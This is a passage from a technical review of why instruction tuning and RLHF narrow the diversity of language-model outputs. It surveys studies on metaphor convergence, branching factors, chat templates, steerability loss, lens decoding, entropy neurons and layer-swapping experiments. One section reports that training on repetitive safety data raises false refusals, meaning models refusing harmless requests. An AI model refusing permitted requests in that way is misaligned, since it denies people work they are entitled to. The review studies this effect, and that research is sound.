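| Nostalgia | photograph | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | map | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | compass | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

Averaged over the five topics, the most common choice made up 44% of the Llama base model's outputs when the prompt included a four-word greeting, against 39% after format training. The greeting therefore narrowed the output about as much as a light round of instruction tuning. This is the best evidence that a base model can already write as narrowly as an assistant.

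This result is weaker evidence that the base model is narrow in general. A base model continues the kind of text it appears to have been given, and the most plausible continuation of a list of clichés is another cliché. When the researchers gave Llama three different but equally familiar metaphors, 99% of its answers about time used a river or a thief. When they gave it three less conventional metaphors, built on a library, a garden and a kettle, that share fell to 29%, and the remaining answers compared time to 26 other things. Examples taken from nature shifted the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. The same weights can produce a narrow or a broad distribution, depending largely on the prompt.

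The greeting may also lead the model to imitate text that earlier chatbots wrote. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, and some developers add instruction data late in base training. Fortier and colleagues mention such data as a possible reason Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other models. If the same is true of other base models, part of their "latent" preference could come from older models' post-training.

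A further difficulty is that training seems to change a model's favourites. In Llama, the base model and the format-trained model share a favourite on only two of the five topics. In Olmo 3, the base model with the greeting compared time to a thief 85% of the time, while the sample answers from all its post-trained checkpoints compare time to a river. Only one answer per checkpoint is printed, so this isn't a measurement, but those answers would be very unlikely if the checkpoints had kept the base model's preference. It seems more likely that post-training moved the concentration from one familiar image to another.

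Fortier and colleagues acknowledge these shifts and suggest that a base model has several possible points of convergence, and that the prompt or the training data selects among them. This is more defensible than the claim that SFT only reveals what is already in the base model. It gives instruction data a large role, because the data would determine which of the familiar answers dominates and by how much. The evidence is limited to short metaphors on five topics, and the training experiments used one base model.

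### The branching factor

Metaphors have the advantage that a reader can name the idea in each one. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, studied the same question with a measure that works on any text. They picture generation as a walk down a tree, where each token is a choice between branches. The branching factor is the effective number of branches at a typical step:

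B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole answer, computed with natural logarithms, and N is the answer's length in tokens. A tree with B branches at every step and a depth of N has B^N endpoints, and B^N is the effective number of answers.

There are too many possible answers to list, so Yang and colleagues estimated H from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and averaged it over the answer. For long ones, they used the average of −log p for the tokens the model sampled, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. They tested base and aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories.

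The aligned models' branching factor was usually between a fifth and a half of the base models'. The gap was widest at the start of the answer, where the base model could have 12 effective choices per token and the aligned model 1.2. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the aligned model about 2.5.

In most tasks, the branching factor also fell over the course of an answer, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginnings of some answers and measured what followed. They found that the decline was largely independent of the task. The branching factor falls as a model conditions on more of its own text, and alignment affects how low the branching factor starts and how steeply it falls. Unexpected text in the middle of an answer raises it again for a while.

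In an experiment similar to the one with a greeting in the metaphor study, Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model, with words such as "Sure", and the branching factor dropped quickly. They hypothesize that alignment steers a model towards stock phrases that lead into predictable paths the base model already has, rather than fundamentally changing what the model does.

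The experiment shows that predictable paths exist in the base model and that an assistant's opening leads into them, but it doesn't show that alignment works only by choosing the opening. If alignment worked only this way, a base model given the right opening should produce the same distribution of answers as the aligned model, but the metaphor study found that the two models favoured different answers. An opening written by an aligned model can also contain information about the answer that follows, which would make any continuation easier to predict.

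The branching factor is also an unreliable count of ideas. Because it is an average over tokens, padding lowers it. Suppose a model's twenty-token metaphors have a branching factor of 3, and the model then learns to put the same twenty-token polite introduction before each one. The number of different answers is unchanged, but the branching factor falls to the square root of 3, about 1.7. Padding surely explains some of the difference at the start of answers, since assistants tend to open with set phrases. Yang and colleagues also measured entropy after a top-p cut at 0.9, which probably enlarges the difference because it can leave a concentrated distribution with a single token.

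### Chat templates

Developers wrap each message to an assistant in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Every example used in instruction tuning includes these markers. In the branching-factor comparison, the aligned models received their templates, so the comparison combined the effects of different weights and a different prompt.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt format and kept the models' weights fixed. They gave five instruction-tuned models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the same requests with the full chat template and as bare instructions. The nine tasks included explanations, stories, and open requests for news, travel destinations and books. Output was more diverse with the bare instruction in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For very short stories, the semantic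 diversity of a Llama 3 model's output doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. When asked for random news, one model wrote almost entirely about science with the template and about many subjects without it.

Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones recovered only a little diversity. Plain labels for the user and the assistant recovered more, but the output still varied less than with the bare instruction. The model's next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens was also lower with the template. On most tasks, neither raising the temperature nor asking the model to be creative made up for the diversity lost with the template. For the longer stories, asking for creativity raised diversity from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

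Yun and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the structure of the template, and a training experiment in the same study can test that explanation. They instruction-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same data, once with the template and once without. If the template itself causes the narrowing, the model trained without it should produce text about as diverse as the other model does when the template is removed.

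| Measure | Template in training and in use | Template in training only | No template at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, WritingPrompts stories | 0.425 | 0.551 | 0.526 |
| Diversity, ROCStories | 0.365 | 0.474 | 0.398 |
| Diversity, Story Cloze | 0.377 | 0.456 | 0.391 |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| Accuracy, formatting instructions (IFEval) | 31% | 16% | 31% |

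Training without a template recovered about 80% of the difference on WritingPrompts, but 31% and 18% on the two sets of short stories. Yun and colleagues describe the two template-free conditions as equally diverse, but the short-story results don't support this. In those tasks, a model trained and prompted with bare instructions wrote nearly as narrowly as the one trained and prompted with a template. Output there seems to narrow when the prompt looks like the training examples, whatever form they took.

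Without its template, the instruction-tuned model scored 24% on the mathematics problems and 16% on the formatting instructions, compared with 26% and 18% for the base model. It had lost the whole benefit of its training on these two tests, so part of its extra diversity is probably the ordinary diversity of a base model, including answers that don't do what the user asked. In another test, a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each question. At every number of samples, it scored the best answers with the template higher than the best of the more varied answers without it.

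The template results are still relevant to the origin of the narrowing. Leaving out a few markers brings back much of the broader distribution, so instruction tuning did not remove it from the weights. The trained model's output is less varied when the prompt resembles the training data than when it doesn't. This fits with Peeperkorn and colleagues' finding, in a different set of models, that finished models' stories are less diverse in chat format.

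### Losing the other view

All these experiments concern what a model says by default. Even if that default is narrow, a user who wants another metaphor may be able to get one by asking. Verbalized Sampling shows that fully trained assistants can list alternatives that they rarely give on their own. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can also remove this ability. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which it stops giving another perspective when the user asks for it.

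Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The two answers to each question express opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. The researchers trained separate copies of a model towards each end, using only multiple-choice questions, and tested them on questions left out of the training. A question counted as steerable if the model chose the requested answer both when told to favour one end and when told to favour the other. In a recognition test, the model had to say which answer expressed a given end.

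The table gives averages over the twelve copies of Llama 3.1. The last column covers a further round of training on recognition questions alone. For the free-form rows, a language model rated answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means full agreement with the trained or requested side.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
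| Both sides followed on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form, requested side | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training made the trained answer the model's default within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With further training, the model could no longer choose the other answer on request. The effect was nearly as strong on questions about work and family, which the training never covered.

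Scores fell much less when the models answered in their own words. When asked to argue against the side they had been trained on, they scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end, which was still on the requested side of neutral. Some checkpoints that almost never picked the requested option could still argue for it in prose. Much of the drop from 88% to 0.9% therefore seems specific to the multiple-choice format used in training.

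The DPO experiments separate the two kinds of narrowing most clearly, showing that a model can have an almost completely one-sided default and still give the other view when asked. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with a KL weight of 2, the largest they tried (their β is the inverse of this weight), it chose the trained side by default on almost every question but remained steerable on more than 80% of them. At a KL weight of 0.05, it was steerable on fewer than 25%.

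The RLHF results were less consistent. The model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at a KL weight of 0.2 and on 90% at 0.02, roughly as theory predicts. Flipping a quarter of the preference labels made no difference at the smallest weight, because the reward model still learned to favour the majority's side on nearly every question. In free-form answers, though, steerability depended on the length of training and not on the KL weight. If anything, runs with larger KL weights ended up less steerable, which doesn't fit the general claim that more training pressure reduces steerability.

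The study shows that the default and the capacity can change separately, which comparisons of ordinary answers can't reveal. But neither one measures output diversity. A default of 100% means that the trained side was the likelier answer to every question, whether the model gave it 51% of the time or always. The training was also far more one-sided than any real post-training.

### A narrow default and a lost capacity

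The difference has consequences for what must have changed inside the network. One can write a model's answer distribution as a mixture over contexts c, the kinds of text that the prompt might belong to:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c), summed over all contexts c

Suppose a base model treats a request for a metaphor about time as part of a list of stock phrases with 20% probability, and as part of a literary text with 80% probability. It writes about a river 90% of the time in the first context and 10% of the time in the second, so the river's overall share is 26%. If training raises the probability of the stock context to 95%, the river's share rises to 86%, although the model writes exactly as before within each context. A prompt that makes the literary context certain lowers the share to 10%.

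A narrow default can arise from a change in which context the model assumes. The greeting, the conventional examples and the chat template all behave as if they changed p(c | x). A small shift in a signal that marks the text as an assistant's answer for later layers would be enough to cause this, even if the network has no explicit list of contexts. A late adjustment that favours a few tokens whenever that signal is present would also be enough.

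If the model has lost a capacity, training has made a different change, altering p(y | x, c) itself. The model would then write about a river 86% of the time even when the user has asked for something literary. Either the network no longer works out what the request calls for, or it does but the result no longer reaches the output. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to try to distinguish these cases. On most questions where steering failed, the model also couldn't identify the requested side, so simple refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of the failures.

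The recovery after recognition training suggests that one-sided SFT had not erased the underlying knowledge. Steerability rose from almost nothing to over 90% after a small number of updates, none of which included a request to adopt a side. But the gain may not all be recovery, because the extra training also made the models better at recognition than they were before any training. In a parallel test on political survey questions, the original model recognized both sides on only 13% of questions and the retrained one on 64%. The recognition prompts also closely resemble the steering prompts, as Dierking and colleagues point out. A control that gave the original model the same recognition training would help show how much of the gain was recovery.

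If a different prompt fully restored the missing variety, that would show that the weights can still produce the alternatives. It still would not show where in the network the narrowing arises, because it would not tell us whether the hidden states represent those alternatives while the model writes its default answer.

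## What hidden states show layer by layer

For a fixed prompt, a model's hidden states are the same on every run until the sampling program draws the first token, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Fifty runs of the same request for a metaphor about time therefore produce the same vectors at every layer. The answers can differ only because of the random draws, and the next-token probabilities computed after the last layer determine how widely those draws range. Likewise, all answers that begin with "Time is a" have identical hidden states up to that point. The single vector at "a" determines the probabilities of "river", "thief" and "candle", so the next word can vary only within the range of words that vector makes likely.

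### Entropy, continuations and prompts

Three quantities measured in hidden states are easy to confuse, partly because papers use words such as "entropy" and "collapse" for all of them.

Decoded entropy measures how widely next-token probabilities spread when they are decoded from a layer's hidden state. At the last layer, these are the model's actual probabilities. Their entropy, summed over the tokens of an answer and averaged over runs, equals the entropy of the whole answer. It therefore directly reflects how much repeated answers vary, although it treats two wordings of the same idea as different answers. At earlier layers, its connection to this variation is looser and depends on the decoding method.

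The spread across continuations is the distance between hidden states from different runs after their texts have diverged. It is relevant to how much repeated answers vary, but it is a poor guide to where in the network the narrowing arises, because each sampled word becomes input to the first layer. Suppose two models have identical layers and differ only in the output head. After "Time is a", the first model gives "river", "thief" and "teacher" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the second gives them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Two runs pick different words 66% of the time in the first model and 18% in the second. If all three words lead to hidden states equally far apart, the average distance between runs at the next token is 72% smaller in the second model. This difference appears at every layer, even though the layers are identical. Feeding both models the same texts avoids the problem,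 but the variety then comes from those texts instead of the models' own sampling.

The spread across prompts is how much hidden states differ between inputs, such as a thousand unrelated documents. It is the measure least related to how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary. A model with one fixed answer to each question would still need hidden states that distinguish the questions, so its spread across prompts could be large.

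### The logit lens

The usual way to decode a middle layer is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. As *TriLens* (2026) writes it, the formula is

p(ℓ) = softmax(W × Norm(h(ℓ)))

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final normalization step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and W is the output head. The method is plausible because each layer adds its adjustment to a running total, so the total after any layer has the same form as the final one. At the last layer, the lens gives exactly the model's real output.

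Hidden states from early layers decode badly because training doesn't require them to suit the output head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose second layer stores information about a token's position in directions the output head ignores. Applying the output head to that layer then produces gibberish or a nearly even spread of probability over the vocabulary.

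In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) treated each layer of 50 models, decoded with the logit lens, as a separate language model and measured how much the layers differ. The median KL divergence was 3.0 bits per byte of text between neighbouring layers and 0.40 between a base model and its fine-tuned version. A typical step from one layer to the next thus changes the decoded distribution several times as much as fine-tuning changes the output. Kishino and colleagues warn that the readings from shallow layers contain substantial noise, so a small difference between two models at those layers could easily be due to noise.

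*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates both the use and the limits of the lens. The study gave a 28-layer model prompts that strongly suggested a particular word, with and without an instruction not to say it. Through the first 22 layers, the lens gave the word almost no probability in any condition. The probabilities separated only in the last six layers. When the instruction worked, the word's final probability was 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction. When it failed, the probability was 0.86 with the instruction and 0.94 without it.

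A near-zero reading before the last six layers can mean either that nothing about the answer is settled yet or that the information is present in a form the output head can't read. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports evidence for the second possibility from other models. The study used linear regressions to predict the length of a response from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The fit was best about halfway through the network, where it explained 75% of the variation in length for a Llama model, 93% for a Qwen model and 51% for a Mistral model. Information about the whole response is therefore available well before the final layers. In the Qwen model, though, the regression already explained 77% of the variation at the first measured layer, so much of that information may simply reflect the kind of question. The study also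 predicted length, not diversity. Since the hidden state is the same on every run, it can predict the typical length of the answers to a prompt but not how they differ from one another.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned translation for each layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W × Norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) starts as the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, so before training the tuned lens is the ordinary logit lens. Researchers then adjust A(ℓ) and the offset b(ℓ) to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the decoded ones, while keeping the model fixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the tuned lens shows that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. But in an exploratory test on yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced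 one lens with the other and found no significant effect on its results.

Even with better decoding, the entropy of a middle layer doesn't measure how many words the model could still choose. Suppose the model ends up certain of "river" in half of all contexts and certain of "thief" in the other half, but a translation of layer 10 can't yet tell the two kinds of context apart. The tuned lens does best by assigning each word a probability of 50%, so its entropy at layer 10 is one bit, although the model has only one option in any context. A fall in entropy from layer 10 to the final layer would then reflect the model working out the context, with no loss of alternatives.

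The tuned lens also complicates comparisons between a base model and an assistant. If researchers train a separate lens for each model, part of any difference may come from the lenses. If they use the base model's lens for both, it may decode the assistant's hidden states less well.

### Entropy profiles

Entropy is often described as high in early layers and dropping sharply in later ones. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this account, citing earlier work. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Lens* that this description fits only some model families.

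One study applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the entropy of each decoded distribution, producing an entropy profile for each generated token. It compared 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau through the middle layers, and fell only near the end. Models of different sizes in the same family had similar profiles when depth was expressed as a fraction of the total number of layers.

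Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidate words and a fall as the model pruning them. They define the candidates as the most probable tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. Changes in entropy tracked changes in the number of candidates, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88 in four models, and neighbouring layers shared many of their candidates. Entropy is therefore a fair summary of the decoded distributions, but those distributions may not describe what the early layers represent. The low entropy in the first layers of the Llama models could be an artifact of applying the output head to vectors it was never trained to decode.

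The profiles also differ by text format. Ali and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on various topics, then tested whether a simple classifier could recognize the format from the profiles alone. Its area under the ROC curve was 98.7% for a Gemma model and 97.8% for a Llama model, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier did nearly as well at telling apart three tasks based on short stories: continuing the story, counting its words and naming its main idea.

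These scores show that the profiles differ reliably between formats, but not which layers are responsible. Each profile includes the last layer, where the entropy is that of the real output, and poems may have less predictable words than chat logs. Entropy also varies from token to token within any text, so a model that wrote the same poem every time would still have a recognizable poem profile.

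Ali and colleagues did not measure the diversity of repeated answers, and they list the effect of fine-tuning and RLHF as an open question. Their one relevant hint comes from skipping selected layers and measuring exam accuracy. In the base version of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, skipping the layers where entropy rose most lowered accuracy more than skipping those where it fell most. In the instruction-tuned version, the opposite was true. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no such reversal, so the result may be specific to one checkpoint.

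### Entropy neurons

If post-training narrowed the output at the very end of the network, entropy neurons would be a natural place for it to happen. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward part, and it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons, which are in the last layer, can change the spread of the output probabilities while hardly affecting which word ranks first.

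The explanation depends on the final normalization, which divides the hidden state x by its standard deviation, σ. Leaving out details, the scores for the vocabulary are

z = W x / σ

Suppose a neuron adds a vector n that the output head maps to almost nothing, so that W n ≈ 0. The product W(x + n) is nearly the same as W x, but the standard deviation rises from σ to σ′, so all the scores shrink by the same factor, σ/σ′. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to σ′/σ. The probabilities become more even, but their order stays the same.

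Stolfo and colleagues found that the output head in GPT-2 Small nearly erases about a dozen directions in the model's 768-dimensional hidden states. The entropy neurons have unusually large weights, yet they write almost exclusively to these directions. The researchers then set each neuron's activity to its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the normalization factor held fixed. Holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. Similar neurons exist in the Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models they tested.

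If entropy neurons were less active, an assistant's output would be more concentrated, but no alternative would be removed from the hidden states. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether these neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models, mainly in the Llama and Mistral families. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and chose the ten whose vectors affect the vocabulary scores most evenly. The base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

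Both selection criteria depend only on the weights, so the comparison shows that post-training barely changes which neurons are selected or their output vectors, but not how active they are. If earlier layers changed, the same neurons could fire less often and sharpen the output. Comparing their activity on the same text in both models would test this.

Another reason to doubt that entropy neurons are the main cause is that, like a temperature setting, they leave the ranking of words almost unchanged, while post-training often seems to change a model's most likely answer. In the metaphor experiments with Olmo 3, the base model favoured a thief, but the assistant's sample answers used a river. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. These neurons can change the ranking because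 they shift the distribution towards or away from common words. Du and colleagues did not examine them, and neither study measured output diversity.

### Intrinsic dimension

Other researchers study the shape that hidden states form as a cloud of points, without reference to the vocabulary. The intrinsic dimension of such a cloud is the number of independent ways to move within it. A wire bent through a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, although each point on it has three spatial coordinates.

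Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, measured the intrinsic dimension of individual texts. They fed each text to a model and treated each token's last-layer hidden state as a point. Scientific prose had a dimension of about 8, encyclopedic text about 9, and creative or opinionated writing about 10.5. The ranking was nearly the same with three different models. Dimension was higher in texts with a varied vocabulary and lower in texts whose sentences repeated one another's words.

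After controlling for text length, Pedashenko and colleagues found essentially no correlation between intrinsic dimension and entropy. Intrinsic dimension depends only on how the hidden states lie relative to each other, while entropy also depends on where the output head's vectors lie. The same cloud of hidden states can produce higher entropy when many near-synonyms have vectors close to it than when few do.

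Intrinsic dimension measures variety within a text, not variety between answers. Fifty copies of one rich story would each score about 10.5. The hidden states also come from the model that reads the text, which need not be the one that wrote it. The measure can therefore show that two groups of texts differ, but not where in the writing model the narrowing arose. A high score isn't always a good sign, because disconnected text from weaker models scored extremely high. Base models sometimes write such text.

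Pedashenko and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which texts by early GPT models had a lower intrinsic dimension than human texts, a difference clear enough to help detect the model texts. They also cite a 2024 study in which the gap shrank for newer models. Newer models still give homogeneous answers, so a smaller gap in intrinsic dimension evidently doesn't mean that their output is as varied as human writing.

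### The spread across prompts at each training stage

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, come closest to tracking the geometry through post-training while also measuring a related outcome. They fed many different texts to a model, took the hidden state of each text's last token, and computed the effective rank of these vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions they vary in. Like the Vendi score, effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, in this case the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance.

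In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.1, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, and fell during RLVR. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call the stages where it rises "entropy-seeking", meaning the entropy of these variance shares, not of the next token.

In samples that Fortier and colleagues drew from the same model, DPO removed about a third of the output diversity left after SFT, while RLVR had little effect. So during DPO, repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike even as hidden states spread out across prompts. The two studies used different prompts, but this is what one would expect if DPO taught the model to distinguish prompts more finely while giving each a more predictable answer.

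The study's own evidence about output concerns RLVR. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR was more likely than the model before RLVR to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. This suggests that some rare routes to a solution became even rarer while the effective rank was falling. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. A model with more concentrated next-token probabilities would lose rare solutions regardless of how the spread across prompts changed.

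The researchers measured intermediate layers during base training but report only the last layer for post-training. During base training, the rank first collapsed, then expanded two- or threefold, then contracted. These phases appeared throughout the network, so the researchers chose to follow only the last layer. That is reasonable for tracking a global trend, but it leaves open whether the changes in post-training are as uniform across layers.

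### Repetitive safety data

Training on data with little variety tests more directly whether narrow examples change the geometry. Safety data suits this test because it pairs many different harmful requests with similar refusals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the variety of safety data before training on it. In one collection of refusals, only 4.8% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction answers.

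Liu and colleagues' tool, FlowLens, collects the hidden state of each prompt's final token from every layer and applies principal component analysis to the pooled vectors. This finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 examples, with a rising share of safety data.

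| Share of safety data | Alignment with the model trained without it | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety data concentrates the variance of hidden states in a few directions, especially between 40% and 60% of the way through the network, and that this concentration causes false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request.

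The alignment score is weak evidence of concentration, because it compares the direction of a principal component (the third, in Liu and colleagues' work) in two models, not the share of variance along it. When two components have similar variance, a small change in the data can swap or mix them, which lowers the score even if the hidden states are no more concentrated. The refusal figures are also puzzling, since 63% is very high for a model that saw no safety examples. A training penalty on concentrated variance in the middle layers provides stronger evidence, since it lowered false refusals by more than 35 percentage points, though it could have worked partly by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the model.

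Variance also doesn't show how much a direction matters to the output. Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%. A model could therefore concentrate its variance in directions that have little influence on the next word, or lose alternatives that depended on directions with almost no variance.

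Liu and colleagues measured diversity in the training data but not in the output. False refusals are a form of homogeneity across prompts, because many different requests receive much the same reply. But the false refusal rate doesn't show whether repeated answers to one harmless request became more alike.

### Training effects and run-to-run noise

All these comparisons attribute the difference between two checkpoints to the training between them. Some of that difference is due to chance, because repeating the training with another random seed would have produced a different checkpoint. Chen, Le and colleagues measured how much in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026).

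They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. For 500 passages of general text, they recorded which pairs of features, one at layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B and one at layer 22, were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the fraction of their combined links that appear in only one of them.

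| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 |
| DPO, 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

In both models, SFT changed the links more than any two SFT runs differed from each other. DPO changed them only about as much as its reruns differed, and the effect of a light round of reinforcement learning was indistinguishable from noise. Such a result doesn't prove that training had no effect, because the noise could hide a change that all the runs shared. The contrast between SFT and DPO is also partly due to DPO's learning rate, which was a tenth of SFT's.

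The number of reruns limits how certain this result can be. If SFT did nothing beyond what a rerun does, the starting model would be equivalent to one more rerun. With four reruns, it would still fall outside the group by chance up to 1 time in 5, however large the gap. Chen and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, and the starting model fell outside the group in every comparison, which lowers that bound to 1 in 21.

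Chen and colleagues found that 1% of the active features at layer 22 of the Qwen base model already received 42.7% of the total link weight. The concentration was the same after reinforcement learning, so anyone who looked only at the trained model could have mistaken it for a result of training. After subtracting the base model's values, they found changes of less than 1% in the measures of narrowing they could use for reinforcement learning.

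The study did not measure the diversity of repeated answers. Its SFT data consisted of 900 examples of calling software functions, which is far from creative writing, and a change in which features are active together does not necessarily mean a loss of variety. Chen and colleagues claim only that the structure changed, not the mechanism, because causal tests of the altered links gave mixed results. The main lesson for studies of homogeneity is that a difference between one base model and one assistant needs to be compared with reruns, which most of the layer-by-layer studies lack.

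### Where a difference appears and where it arises

No published study appears to compare a base model with the assistant trained from it layer by layer and relate the result to the diversity of repeated answers, or to do the same for human and model text. Work on hidden states is scattered, so such a study could exist under another name. Ali and colleagues measured every layer but did not examine the effect of post-training, while Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed post-training but reported only the last layer.

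Even a complete set of measurements would leave the origin uncertain. Let h be the hidden state that enters a layer in the base model and f(h) what the layer adds to it, and let h′ and f′ be the same for the assistant. The difference between the two additions splits into two parts:

f′(h′) − f(h) = [f′(h′) − f(h′)] + [f(h′) − f(h)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the layer's new weights. The right-hand bracket is what the old weights would have done with the changed input, so it comes from earlier layers or earlier tokens. A lens shows only their combined effect.

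Suppose post-training changes only layer 5, which now marks the text as an assistant's answer in a direction that the output head ignores. Layer 27 keeps its base-model weights, but it responds to the mark by raising the score of "river" over the alternatives. The logit lens would then show the two models' predictions matching through layer 26 and separating at layer 27. It would show the same pattern if post-training had changed only layer 27. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to run one model's layers on the other model's hidden states.

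## Experiments that swap or steer layers

Patching replaces hidden states in one run of a network with hidden states from another run. In most of the experiments below, one run comes from a starting model and the other from a descendant, which is the starting model after further training. The two models have the same layer structure and vector sizes, so the late layers of one can continue a computation that the other began.

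### Four combinations of early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cut each network about 60% of the way through, for example at layer 19 of 32, into upstream layers before the cut and late layers after it. Pairing the upstream layers of a base model or its descendant with the late layers of either model gives four combinations.

To choose what to measure, Zhou let both models continue the same prompt, always with the most probable token, until they first disagreed. Suppose that the base model picks "thief" at that point and the descendant picks "river". The outcome is the margin between the two tokens' scores:

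m = z(river) − z(thief)

Every combination uses the descendant's final normalization and output head, so changes in the head can't affect the comparison. The invented margins below show what different kinds of training would produce if the margin were −1 in the base model and 2 in the descendant.

| What post-training changed | Base upstream, base late | Base upstream, new late | New upstream, base late | New upstream, new late |
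|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an upstream layer | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only a late layer | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Both, and neither works alone | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

If only an upstream layer changed, swapping in the descendant's late layers adds nothing to the margin. If only a late layer changed, the swap adds 3 with either model's upstream layers. If the two changes work only together, the swap adds 3 with the descendant's upstream layers and nothing with the base model's. Zhou's interaction is the gain with the descendant's upstream layers minus the gain with the base model's, so it is 3 in the last case and 0 in the other two.

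Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.759 to the margin when they received the base model's upstream states and 2.439 when they received the instruction-tuned model's. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was 1.680. It was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 for Llama 3.1 to 2.53 for Mistral. The late layers typically multiplied the odds of the instruction-tuned model's token over the base model's by about 2 with base upstream states and by more than 11 with instruction-tuned ones.

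These results count against a self-contained change in the late layers. If post-training had only trained those layers to raise the scores of certain words, they should have raised them about as much when given the base model's states, but they kept less than a third of their effect. However, swapping the upstream layers first and the late layers second gives the same interaction of 1.680, so the figure equally shows that the upstream changes depend on the late ones.

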